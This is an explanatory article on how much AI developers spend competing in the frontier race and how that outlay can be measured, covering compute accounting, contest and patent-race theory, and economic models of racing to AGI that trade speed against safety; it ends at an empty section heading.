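# How much AI developers spend in competitive races, and whether the spending can be tracked

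## What counts as a developer's outlay?

AI developers are the companies that build large AI models, the software behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A few of them compete to build the most capable model, and executives and reporters describe this competition as a race. Most of the money goes on computing power, which Axios called "the currency of the AI race" in *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). How much does each developer spend on the race, and could anyone outside the company check?

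A developer's outlay is everything it spends to compete in a given period, including computing power, salaries, data and the purchase of other companies. It is hard to measure because the cost of using the same chips for the same work over a year can correctly be given as $1 billion, $2 billion or $5 billion, depending on who owns them and which line of the accounts one reads.

### Chips, compute and the companies that use them

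An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. One such operation is called a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Chips are usually compared with the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. The H100's theoretical top speed is 1,979 trillion operations a second on short, 8-bit numbers. The research organisation Epoch AI uses that speed to put different chips on one scale. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts a chip with twice the H100's theoretical speed as two H100-equivalents.

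Compute is the computing work done on these chips. One can measure it in operations, chip-hours or money, and convert roughly between these units. An H100 running for an hour at its rated speed performs about 7 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations (FLOP). Real workloads fall well short of that, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Total FLOP, an amount of work, is different from FLOP per second, which is a speed.

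Developers use compute for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well on the data it receives. The run that produces a released model is called the final training run, but developers also do a great deal of computing beforehand on experiments, failed runs and the generation of artificial training data. Research compute includes all of this and the final run. Inference means running a trained model, whether to answer a customer or to help the company's own engineers. Many chips can do either job. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to its prospectus (the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public), quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The size of a chip bill therefore doesn't show how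 much of it went into research.

Who pays for the chips depends on the kind of developer. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are independent laboratories, rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, which sell the use of their data centres by the hour or under contracts lasting years. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI sit inside larger companies that typically allocate chips to them. Outsiders have to guess how the parent company splits its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and ordinary products such as advertising, so Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind in late 2025 ranges from around 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Chinese start-ups such as MiniMax and Z.ai also build large models, but in a much smaller market. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn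 together.

These categories overlap. Anthropic rents chips from SpaceXAI, a direct rival. Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and also compete with the company, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes. A payment between two such companies may therefore be a cost to one competitor in the race and income to another.

### Four measures of spending

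Reports on AI spending mix up four quantities. Cash spent is the money a company pays out during a period. An expense is a cost that accountants record in the period when the company uses what it bought, regardless of when it pays. Capital expenditure is money spent on lasting assets such as chips and buildings. Accountants spread this cost over several years as an expense called depreciation. A multi-year commitment is a promise to pay in the future, and the company may pay nothing when it signs.

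If a developer pays a cloud company in December for chips that it will start using in January, the cash leaves in the old year but the expense is recorded in the new one. Anthropic, for instance, recognises its compute costs "as compute becomes available to us", according to Tom's Hardware. Pay in the form of shares is also recorded as an expense, although no cash leaves the company.

Some accounting losses have nothing to do with competing. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of it came from convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that investors can swap for shares, so they gain value when the company does, and Anthropic's accounts record that gain as a loss. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held about $131.7 billion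 in cash and short-term investments. The difference of $9.4 billion understates Anthropic's total spending to that date, because the company had also spent money it received from customers.

Capital expenditure misleads in another way. Large cloud companies publish their totals, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their AI-related capital expenditure for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, but part of that money buys capacity for later years or keeps existing systems running. Adding different companies' spending together can also count the same chips twice. When Amazon buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, the purchase goes into Amazon's capital expenditure and the rent into Anthropic's expenses.

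Commitments produce the largest headline figures, but they are a poor guide to this year's outlay. They are better evidence of what a developer expects to need and how hard it would find it to stop. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the version of Anthropic's prospectus dated 10 November 2026 disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, of which only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Much of the rest stretches as far as 2045. Some commitments are also firmer than others. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that about 80 per cent of an earlier total of $518 billion was either impossible to cancel or payable regardless of use, while Anthropic could leave most of its agreements with Elon Musk's xAI at 90 days' notice. The totals also exclude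 some likely spending. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount.

### An illustrative example: 100,000 chips

Take an imaginary developer that needs 100,000 H100-class chips for a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so at a rent of $2.50 per chip-hour the bill comes to

100,000 × 8,760 × $2.50 = $2.19 billion.

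If the developer instead buys the chips and a data centre to house them, for a combined $50,000 a chip, it pays $5 billion in cash at the start. If the accounts spread that sum evenly over five years, the expense is $1 billion a year, before power and staff. A developer that signs a five-year rental contract at $2.19 billion a year pays only that amount in the first year but commits to $10.95 billion in total.

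| Illustrative case, in billions of dollars | Cash in year one | Expense in year one | Capital expenditure | Commitment at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for one year | 2.19 | 2.19 | 0 | 2.19 |
| Rent under a five-year contract | 2.19 | 2.19 | 0 | 10.95 |
| Buy, and pay at once | 5.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0 after payment |

The first-year compute is the same in every row, about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the chips' rated speed. A newspaper could truthfully report that the developer had spent $1 billion, $2.19 billion or $5 billion on it, or had pledged almost $11 billion.

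The inputs are round but realistic numbers. Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026, according to the index introduced in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and rents have risen since. For purchases, Epoch AI estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. An H100 accounts for about 1,275 watts, so each chip costs roughly $56,000 on that estimate. Running costs add little. Epoch AI puts the cost of operating a one-gigawatt site at $0.9 billion a year, which implies just over $0.1 billion a year for a site of this size.

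The renter's expense is therefore about $1 billion a year higher than the owner's. Part of the difference is the cloud company's profit. The rest covers the cost of raising the $5 billion through loans or shares, and the risk that the chips will sit idle or lose their value early. The buyer in the example bears that risk itself.

Annual depreciation depends as much on the equipment's assumed lifetime as on its price. Depreciation on the same purchase would be $1.67 billion a year over three years instead of five, and $0.83 billion a year over six. Epoch AI's cost model of a one-gigawatt data centre, which also includes the cost of capital, gives about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Nobody yet knows how long the current chips will last. A chip that wears out on schedule should get cheaper to rent, but rents for H100s rose 35 per cent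 between January and the autumn of 2026, according to data from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Two developers with the same machines could still report quite different expenses because their accountants assumed different lifetimes.

### Money, compute and progress

An observer could try to track the money each developer spends, the compute it obtains, or its progress towards the prize, usually understood as the most capable model and the profits that come with it. These three measures do not always rise and fall together.

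The amount of compute that a given sum buys varies. On the SemiAnalysis index, the one-year rent for an H100 was $1.70 an hour in October 2025. Renting the example's 100,000 chips for a year would have cost $1.49 billion at that price and $2.06 billion at the price of the following March, so a developer's bill could have risen by 38 per cent without its gaining any chips. Discounts and cheaper types of chip also make it harder to infer compute from spending. Anthropic reportedly spent 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, yet a memo to OpenAI's investors put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at the end of that year at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, measured in electrical power. Epoch AI, which compares the two figures, suggests explanations including late growth in Anthropic's capacity, cheaper chips and differences in accounting. The memo's figure for Anthropic may also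 be unreliable because it describes a competitor's capacity.

With a good estimate of the rental price, one can estimate the number of chips from a developer's compute bill. Epoch AI reverses the calculation in the example, dividing the yearly rate of spending by the hourly rent times 8,760, the number of hours in a year. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, this method gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.74 million based on the power capacity OpenAI had disclosed. For the end of 2024, the bill-based estimate was about a third higher than the power-based one. Spending can therefore be used to estimate compute, but the size of the error varies.

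Progress is harder to measure than either. A training run can fail after weeks or months of work, a risk that Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Better software lets a developer achieve the same result with less compute. Even a finished model is hard to measure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* states that developers themselves find many properties of their models difficult to verify. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls compute "a rough proxy for a model's capabilities".

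### Why compute is the easiest to count

Chips are physical objects, so a developer has to buy or rent them, house them and supply them with electricity, whereas a rival can copy an algorithm or a dataset without leaving a trace. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that few companies make the chips, and that one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. A count of chips could therefore start from a small number of factories.

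The leading developers also need more chips than they can easily hide. OpenAI's chips drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to the output of two large nuclear reactors. According to the Board, the compute used to train leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

CSET observed that large companies each tracked their use of compute internally in their own way, and that there was no generally accepted standard for recording it. By contrast, American companies can follow Generally Accepted Accounting Principles when they report their finances. Outside estimators also have to decide what to include. For example, Microsoft has run OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks that the decision whether to count chips like these in the developer's total could shift its estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10 to 25 per cent.

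Even a perfect count of compute would miss part of a developer's outlay, including researchers' salaries and the shares given to staff. Epoch AI could separate staffing from other costs at MiniMax and Z.ai but not at Anthropic. Developers also pay for data and for the people who label or write it, and they buy other companies, sometimes with shares instead of cash. They also spend money on selling their products. Tom's Hardware calculated that partner fees and marketing took about 19 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, compared with about 15 cents for running Claude for paying customers.

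## How much does contest theory say rivals will invest?

A race between AI developers is what economists call a contest, because every participant pays its costs whether or not it wins. Elections, lawsuits and lobbying campaigns are contests too. Corchón's *The theory of contests* traces the field to work that Gordon Tullock and Anne Krueger published from 1967 onwards on rent-seeking, which is spending money to obtain a privilege, such as a monopoly licence, that brings extra profit, or "rent". Rent dissipation is the contestants' total spending as a share of the prize's value. At 100 per cent, they spend as much as the prize is worth, so on average they gain nothing from competing.

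Tullock, Krueger and Richard Posner, who wrote early on the subject, all proposed that rivals would together spend the full value of the prize, as Hinnosaar recounts in *Optimal sequential contests* (2018). Total spending is often lower in later models, where each contestant weighs its own costs and chances. The amount depends on how many rivals there are, how evenly matched they are, how much a small lead in spending improves the chance of winning, and what the rivals know about each other.

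### Tullock's contest

In Tullock's model, a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A firm that spends $30 billion while its rivals together spend $70 billion has a 30 per cent chance of winning. *Success functions in large contests* (Azrieli and Chambers, 2024) describes this rule and its generalisations as by far the most popular way to link spending to the chance of winning when the number of contestants is finite.

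Suppose that the prize is worth V, that one firm spends x and that its rivals together spend Y. The firm's expected profit is

V × x/(x + Y) − x.

An extra dollar raises the firm's chance of winning by Y/(x + Y)². The firm should keep spending until that extra chance is worth exactly the dollar it costs, which happens when

V × Y/(x + Y)² = 1.

If n identical rivals all reason this way and spend the same amount, then Y = (n − 1)x and x + Y = nx. Putting these into the condition gives

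x = (n − 1)V/n² for each firm, and (n − 1)V/n in total.

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no firm can gain by changing only its own choice. The amounts for a $100 billion prize are as follows.

| Number of equal rivals | Each spends ($ billion) | All spend ($ billion) | Expected profit of each ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
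| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

When two rivals each spend $25 billion competing for a $100 billion prize, another $1 billion would raise a firm's chance of winning by about one percentage point. That increase is worth about $1 billion, so neither firm gains by changing its spending. Both would do better if each spent only $5 billion, because each would keep its even chance of winning and expect a profit of $45 billion instead of $25 billion. But a firm that knew its rival would stop at $5 billion could spend $17.4 billion, win 78 per cent of the time and expect a profit of about $60 billion.

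Tullock took the number of rivals as given. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison, in *Efficient rents 2 free entry and efficient rent seeking*, object that a theory should explain how many firms decide to compete. In a simple version of their argument, each firm's expected profit is V/n², as in the last column of the table, but joining the race costs $1 billion before any competing begins. Firms keep joining until the expected profit falls to $1 billion, which happens at ten firms. Together they spend $90 billion on competing and $10 billion on joining, which uses up the whole prize. Part of the prize in Tullock's contest therefore goes unspent only if something keeps more rivals from joining.

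### How decisive is a small lead?

The lottery rule is only one possibility. In some races money helps a little and luck or talent does the rest, while in others a slight advantage in spending settles the matter. Tullock allowed for this by raising each firm's spending to a power r, so that a firm spending x against a single rival spending y wins with probability

xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ).

The exponent r measures decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead in spending raises the chance of winning. In the lottery, r = 1. By the same calculation as before, each firm spends r(n − 1)V/n², so two rivals spend rV/4 each. At r = 0, spending doesn't affect the chance of winning, so nobody spends anything.

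| Decisiveness r | Chance of winning with 10% more spending than one rival | Expected total spending by two equal rivals, for a $100 billion prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51.2% | $25 billion |
| 1 | 52.4% | $50 billion |
| 2 | 54.8% | $100 billion |
| 10 | 72.2% | $100 billion |
| No limit | 100% | $100 billion |

Two equal rivals together spend the whole value of the prize at r = 2, even though outspending the other by 10 per cent raises a firm's chance of winning by less than five percentage points. A race can therefore be ruinously expensive even when a small lead is far from decisive. With more rivals, spending reaches the value of the prize at a lower threshold, r = n/(n − 1), where n is the number of firms. This is 1.5 for three firms and about 1.1 for ten.

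Above the threshold the formula stops working. With r = 3, it implies that two firms would each spend $75 billion, a total of $150 billion for a $100 billion prize. Each would lose $25 billion on average and would do better to spend nothing. But if one firm spent nothing, the other would cut its own spending to almost nothing, and the first would then have a reason to start spending again, so no pair of fixed amounts is stable. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, showed that there is an equilibrium in which both firms choose their spending at random and their expected spending adds up to the whole prize. In equilibrium, expected spending can't exceed the prize for any value of r, because a firm can always avoid a loss by staying out.

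Baye and colleagues compared this result with a 1989 laboratory experiment by Millner and Pratt, in which pairs of participants competed for $8. At r = 1 the average participant spent $2.24, close to the predicted $2, so pairs spent an average of 56 per cent of the prize's value instead of 50. At r = 3 they spent 84 per cent. Millner and Pratt had rejected the theory because they compared that figure with the mistaken prediction of 150 per cent. Baye and colleagues judged it consistent with their corrected equilibrium, though it is still short of the prize's full value. Because the prize was so small, the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of how companies would behave with billions at stake.

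### The all-pay auction

If r grows without limit, the firm that spends the most is certain to win, and the others lose what they spent. Economists call this an all-pay auction. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries worked out its equilibria in *The all-pay auction with complete information* (1996).

There is again no stable pair of fixed amounts. A firm that knew its rival would spend $60 billion would spend slightly more and win the prize. The rival would then want to spend slightly more than that, and the bidding would rise until both approached $100 billion, when the firm about to lose would rather drop to zero. The other could then win by spending almost nothing, and the bidding would start again. In equilibrium, each firm must therefore be unpredictable. It draws its spending from a range of amounts with fixed probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Neither firm has to choose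 its budget at random, as long as its rival can't foresee it.

The probabilities follow from a short argument. Let G(x) be the chance that the rival spends less than x. A firm that spends x then expects to make

G(x) × V − x.

The firm will vary its spending only if every amount in the range brings the same expected profit. For two equal rivals that profit is zero, so G(x) = x/V, which means each firm is equally likely to spend any amount between zero and V. On average, each firm spends V/2 and the two together spend V.

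That is an average, and a single race can turn out very differently. With a prize of $100 billion, the two firms have an even chance of together spending more than $100 billion. The winner spends $66.7 billion on average and the loser $33.3 billion. Combined spending above the value of the prize in one race therefore does not show that the firms miscalculated.

Expected total spending also stays at V however many equal rivals take part. With three, each spends a third of V on average if they all behave alike. Baye and colleagues found infinitely many other equilibria, including some in which one of the three never competes, but expected total spending is V in all of them. In Tullock's lottery, by contrast, going from two active rivals to three raises the total by a third.

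### Unequal rivals

Now suppose the firms differ, and winning is worth $100 billion to one and $50 billion to the other, perhaps because the first has more customers to sell to. In an all-pay auction, the weaker firm will never spend more than $50 billion, so the stronger firm doesn't need to either. The stronger firm is equally likely to spend any amount from zero to $50 billion, for an average of $25 billion. The weaker firm spends nothing half the time and is otherwise equally likely to spend any amount in the same range, for an average of $12.5 billion. Together they spend an average of $37.5 billion. The stronger firm wins three times out of four and expects a profit of $50 billion, while the weaker firm expects to break even.

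If the prize is worth S to the stronger firm and W to the weaker, their expected total spending is (W/2)(1 + W/S) in the all-pay auction and SW/(S + W) in Tullock's lottery. In both models, spending falls as the rivals become less equal.

| Value of the prize to the weaker firm, when it is worth $100 billion to the stronger | Total in Tullock's lottery ($ billion) | Expected total in an all-pay auction ($ billion) |
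|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 50 | 100 |
| $75 billion | 42.9 | 65.6 |
| $50 billion | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| $25 billion | 20 | 15.6 |

Spending falls much more steeply in the all-pay auction. Once the prize is worth less than about 41 per cent as much to the weaker firm as to the stronger, the firms spend less in total in the all-pay auction than in the other contest. Greater decisiveness therefore raises spending when rivals are well matched, but can lower it when they aren't.

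Additional challengers don't necessarily raise total spending. Baye and colleagues describe a result by Hillman and Riley that when every rival values the prize differently, only the two who value it most spend anything. If two challengers each value the prize at $50 billion and behave alike, the expected total is about $36.2 billion, slightly less than if only one of them competed.

The same mathematics applies to firms that value the prize equally but have different costs. Suppose winning is worth $100 billion to both, but one pays twice as much for the same compute. On average, that firm obtains half as much compute as its rival, as in the example above, but each firm spends $25 billion, for a total of $50 billion. The rival's lead would therefore be visible in a count of chips but not in the firms' accounts.

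### Patent races

Tullock's contest and the all-pay auction happen all at once, whereas research takes years and nobody knows when it will succeed. Economists began to model this in the 1970s with patent races, in which the first firm to make a discovery takes the whole reward.

*Market structure and innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which each firm pays a lump sum at the start. The sum determines the firm's hazard rate, which is how likely it is to make the discovery at any moment from then on. A firm's chance of winning is its hazard rate divided by the total for all firms. If one firm has a rate of 0.1 a year and its rivals have 0.3 between them, its chance of winning is one in four.

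This looks much like Tullock's rule, and in one case the two are the same. Hinnosaar shows that Loury's race is equivalent to the lottery if the hazard rate is proportional to investment and firms value a later prize as much as an earlier one. The first table then applies without change. Adding a third firm lowers each firm's investment from $25 billion to $22.2 billion, while the industry's total rises from $50 billion to $66.7 billion. Loury also found that each firm invests less when it faces more rivals, because it has to pay before the race begins and every new rival makes it more likely that the money will be wasted.

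Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper also called *Market structure and innovation*, changed only the way firms pay. Instead of a lump sum, each firm spends at a steady rate until somebody makes the discovery. A firm with hazard rate h that spends x a year, against rivals with a combined rate of a, expects

(V × h − x)/(a + h + d) − F,

where d is the discount rate, the yearly cost of waiting for money, and F is a fixed cost of entering. The result is the opposite of Loury's: each firm now spends more a year when it faces more rivals. An extra rival brings the end of the race closer, so the firm expects to pay its higher budget for a shorter time.

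Much of the disagreement arises because Loury's model counts each firm's total spending, while Lee and Wilde's counts its yearly budget. Suppose that doubling a firm's hazard rate takes four times the money, that waiting costs nothing, that there is no entry cost and that the prize is again $100 billion. In Loury's race, two firms pay $12.5 billion each, and three pay $11.1 billion each. In Lee and Wilde's, the arrival of a third firm raises each firm's yearly budget by 44 per cent but also shortens the expected race by 44 per cent. Each firm's expected spending over the whole race therefore falls from $16.7 billion to $13.3 billion, while the industry's rises from $33.3 billion to $40 billion. In this example, both models predict that a third firm lowers each firm's total spending and raises the industry's. A company's yearly accounts could therefore show rapidly growing spending in a race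 that was becoming cheaper for each participant.

According to Lee and Wilde's summary, Loury also concluded that, for a given number of firms, each invests more in research than is socially optimal. This is because a firm counts the chance of taking the prize from a rival as a gain, but society gains nothing from a change in who wins. The research can still benefit society by bringing the discovery forward, whereas money spent on lobbying might be a pure loss.

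### Races with several rounds

In either of these patent races, a firm is never ahead or behind, because only each firm's current spending matters until someone makes the discovery. Harris and Vickers (1987) instead split the contest into a series of smaller battles. In one version, the first firm to win a set number of battles takes the prize. In the other, a tug-of-war, a firm has to get a set number of wins ahead of its rival. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main finding of the research that followed as a discouragement effect. Rivals spend most when they are level. Once one pulls ahead, the laggard sees little point in spending, and the leader can spend less because it meets less resistance.

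A best-of-three contest shows how this happens. In this example, each round follows Tullock's lottery and the overall prize is $100 billion. At 1–1, the last round is an ordinary contest for the full prize, so each firm spends $25 billion and expects a profit of $25 billion from that point on. At 1–0, the leader gets $100 billion if it wins the round and a position worth $25 billion if it loses, so it has $75 billion at stake. The laggard has only $25 billion at stake, the value of reaching 1–1. Working back to the start in the same way gives the following amounts.

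| Score before the round | First firm spends ($ billion) | Second firm spends ($ billion) | Both spend ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 32.8 |
| 1–0 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 18.8 |
| 1–1 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The loser of the first round cuts its spending by more than two-thirds. If it wins the second round anyway, both firms then spend more than in either earlier round. Their expected combined spending over the whole contest is $64.1 billion, compared with $50 billion in a single lottery. Splitting a race into rounds can therefore raise total spending, even though a lead reduces spending while it lasts.

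Deng and colleagues proved that, however long a series of contests is, expected spending stays below the prize by some margin, so long as some finite run of victories would settle the contest. This doesn't conflict with full dissipation in the all-pay auction, because luck plays a large part in each round of their main model (r is at most 1 in Tullock's formula).

The margin between expected spending and the prize can be very small, however, when a firm has to win a certain number of rounds in a row. A single defeat wipes out the leader's progress, so the laggard always has a reason to keep spending. As the required streak gets longer, expected spending approaches the full prize. In a best-of-many series or a tug-of-war, the margin stays substantial however long the contest lasts, because an early win keeps its value and the leader can build on it. Deng and colleagues suggest that competition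 over emerging technologies can resemble the streak contest when a changing environment keeps upsetting the leader's position.

### When rivals can see each other's spending

In most of these models, the firms choose their budgets at the same time, without seeing what the others have done. Hinnosaar studied a version of Tullock's lottery in which firms commit their money one after another and each sees how much the earlier ones spent.

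When firms commit their spending in turn rather than all at once, two equal firms competing for a $100 billion prize still spend $25 billion each. With three firms, the first spends $35.9 billion, the second $26.3 billion and the third $16.7 billion. Their total is $78.9 billion, compared with $66.7 billion if all three moved at once. The total is higher because an early firm spends heavily to discourage later ones, and they cut back by less than the early firm adds. The first firm expects the largest profit of the three, but that is only $9.6 billion, less than the $11.1 billion it would expect if all three moved at once.

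| Number of rivals | Total if all spend at once ($ billion) | Total if they spend in turn ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7 | 78.9 |
| 4 | 75 | 90.8 |
| 5 | 80 | 95.9 |

Five firms moving in turn would spend about as much as 24 moving at once. Hinnosaar concludes that five to ten firms moving in turn are enough to spend almost the full value of the prize, and offers this as an answer to an old puzzle in the study of rent-seeking, where in simultaneous models it took an unrealistic number of rivals to use up the prize.

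The result depends on each firm choosing its budget once and sticking to it. Hinnosaar notes that Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) considered a case in which the first firm to enter can threaten to invest very heavily if challenged. If rivals believe the threat, none of them enters. Whether visible spending increases investment or keeps rivals out therefore depends on whether the leader can credibly threaten to spend more later. Firms respond differently to news about results. In a best-of-three contest, a clear lead makes both firms spend less.

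### The assumptions behind the numbers

Every figure in these models is a fraction of V, so an error in estimating the prize's value produces a proportional error in the prediction. Firms' own errors about the prize also affect how much they spend. If two rivals both believe that a $100 billion prize is worth $200 billion, each will spend $50 billion in Tullock's lottery, and their combined spending will equal the prize's actual value.

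The standard models also treat the prize as fixed, although research spending may well enlarge it. Suppose two firms compete for a prize that starts at $100 billion, and every dollar either spends adds 50 cents to it. Each dollar then costs the firms a net 50 cents, and they spend $100 billion between them instead of $50 billion. The prize grows to $150 billion, so dissipation is 67 per cent. Betto and Thomas (2024), in *Asymmetric all-pay auctions with spillovers*, found that when spending changes the value of winning, a firm with higher costs and a less valuable prize can sometimes earn more than its rival, and cutting the weaker firm's costs can leave it worse off.

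Spending must also be sunk, meaning that a firm can't get it back. This fits salaries and electricity better than chips, which a developer can use to serve customers or rent out. If firms could recover half of what they spent, their spending before recovery would double. Equipment purchases may therefore overstate how much a company is risking on the race.

The lottery model also assumes that losers get nothing. If the winner gets $100 billion and the runner-up still gets $60 billion, two rivals are competing only for the $40 billion difference. Each would then spend $10 billion, instead of the $25 billion it would spend if the loser got nothing. Where several firms can earn good profits, they should spend much less than the size of the market suggests.

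Finally, the models assume that a firm can raise whatever sum the equilibrium requires. For a prize of $1 trillion, two equal rivals in Tullock's lottery would need $250 billion each, far more than Anthropic had raised by mid-2026. A shortage of money at one firm can also lead its rival to spend less. If one of two firms competing for $100 billion can raise only $10 billion, the other's best response is to spend $21.6 billion instead of $25 billion. Total spending drops from $50 billion to $31.6 billion, and the poorer firm still wins almost a third of the time.

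## What do models of AI competition add?

In the contests described so far, a firm decides only how much to spend, and the worst outcome is losing the money. In economists' models of the AI race, developers also decide how to divide their spending between making a system more capable and making it safe. These models add the risk that a careless winner causes a catastrophe that ruins everyone, including its rivals. Most of them describe a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.

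### Which teams enter the race?

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, stay closest to the standard theory. Each team chooses only how much to spend on research. A team that spends x against a rival's y wins with probability

a × x/(b + x + y),

where a is the best chance that its technology allows and b measures the difficulty of the problem. Unlike in Tullock's lottery, it is possible that nobody succeeds. The teams also have a different goal. Each tries to make its chance of winning as high as possible, provided that it doesn't expect to lose money.

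If the prize is $100 billion, the difficulty b is $10 billion and two teams' best possible chances of winning are 60 and 50 per cent, the stronger team can spend up to $50 billion without expecting a loss, because at that level it has an even chance of winning. The weaker team could spend at most $40 billion without expecting a loss, even if it had no rival. If the stronger team spends $50 billion, the weaker team would expect to lose money by spending anything at all, so it stays out. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the race will never have very many competitors, and in 2018 they counted no more than half a dozen or so serious ones.

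This result depends heavily on the teams' goals. If the stronger team maximised profit instead, it would spend only $8.3 billion, and the weaker team would enter and spend $31.7 billion. If both maximised profit, they would spend $14.6 billion and $10.5 billion.

The model also allows for an intermediate prize, such as a valuable AI product that falls short of AGI. Suppose this prize is worth $25 billion and the stronger team's best chance of getting it is 40 per cent. This adds $10 billion to the team's potential winnings, so it spends $60 billion instead of $50 billion, and its chance of reaching AGI rises from 50 to 51.4 per cent. In Tullock's lottery, a guaranteed prize for the runner-up reduced spending because a firm received it even if it spent nothing. Here a team has to spend to have any chance of the intermediate prize.

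Naudé and Dimitri propose that governments create such prizes by buying advanced AI systems and writing safety requirements into the contracts. They expect this to improve the quality of research but acknowledge that it would also make AGI more likely. They therefore also propose a tax on AGI, with higher rates for more dangerous systems. In the example without an intermediate prize, a 50 per cent tax would cut the stronger team's spending from $50 billion to $20 billion, and a tax above 83 per cent would end the race. The tax would be difficult to apply, because a government would have to grade the system's safety and then collect the money from a company that had just acquired what Naudé and Dimitri model as a dominant technology.

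### Does expensive compute make developers more careful?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed in 2016 that the value of winning an AI race can weaken a team's incentive to take safety precautions. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of compute affects developers that compete on performance and also spend on safety. When the developers are alike, a higher compute price makes the outcome safer only if performance improves faster with scale than safety does.

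If halving a developer's compute halves its system's performance but cuts its safety work by only 30 per cent, a rise in the price of compute leaves the system weaker but better protected relative to its power. If safety work falls by more than performance, the same price rise leaves the system less protected relative to its power. We can't tell whether the rise in chip rents during 2026 made the race safer without knowing how performance and safety work scale with compute.

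Subsidies have equally mixed effects. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the probability of disaster arbitrarily low. Smaller subsidies often do more good if they go to the more productive developer. Subsidizing a developer that is much more cautious than its competitors usually reduces the danger, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more cautious often increases it. A government would therefore need to know how much the developers differ in caution before choosing which to subsidize.

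### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe, which the paper calls "doom". If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

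The model has a critical market size, the number of firms above which they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. As a simplified example, suppose AGI is worth $100 billion to the first firm to build it if all goes well, while a catastrophe costs every firm $300 billion, whoever causes it. At a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, the winner expects to gain $20 billion. If more competitors push the risk to 30 per cent, the winner expects to lose $20 billion, and every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that lets a rival build it faces the same risk with no chance of the prize, and expects to lose $90 billion, so it is better off racing. The critical market size in this example is the number of firms at which the risk passes 25 per cent.

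Dziuda gave the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, saying that firms continue "because other firms are racing". Bueno de Mesquita added that this could explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while they invest billions. Such a firm gets what it wants from a rule that slows everyone, but not from stopping alone.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by another method, treating an investment as an option that a firm can use now or later. It describes a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible despite expected losses. It also argues that well-designed private liability for the damage would deter unsafe deployment.

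In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When there are few firms, it can also lower the risk of catastrophe, because they can spend more on safety. Above the critical size, more resources raise the risk. Limiting compute could therefore make a concentrated industry more dangerous, and a rise in developers' spending is not by itself evidence of a more reckless race.

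Economists disagree about whether more competitors mean more danger. In an earlier model, from *Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), additional players reduce recklessness, although the danger arises only when there are at least two. All players in the model settle on the same level of risky activity, and the most reckless player determines which levels are possible.

### How fast would three laboratories go?

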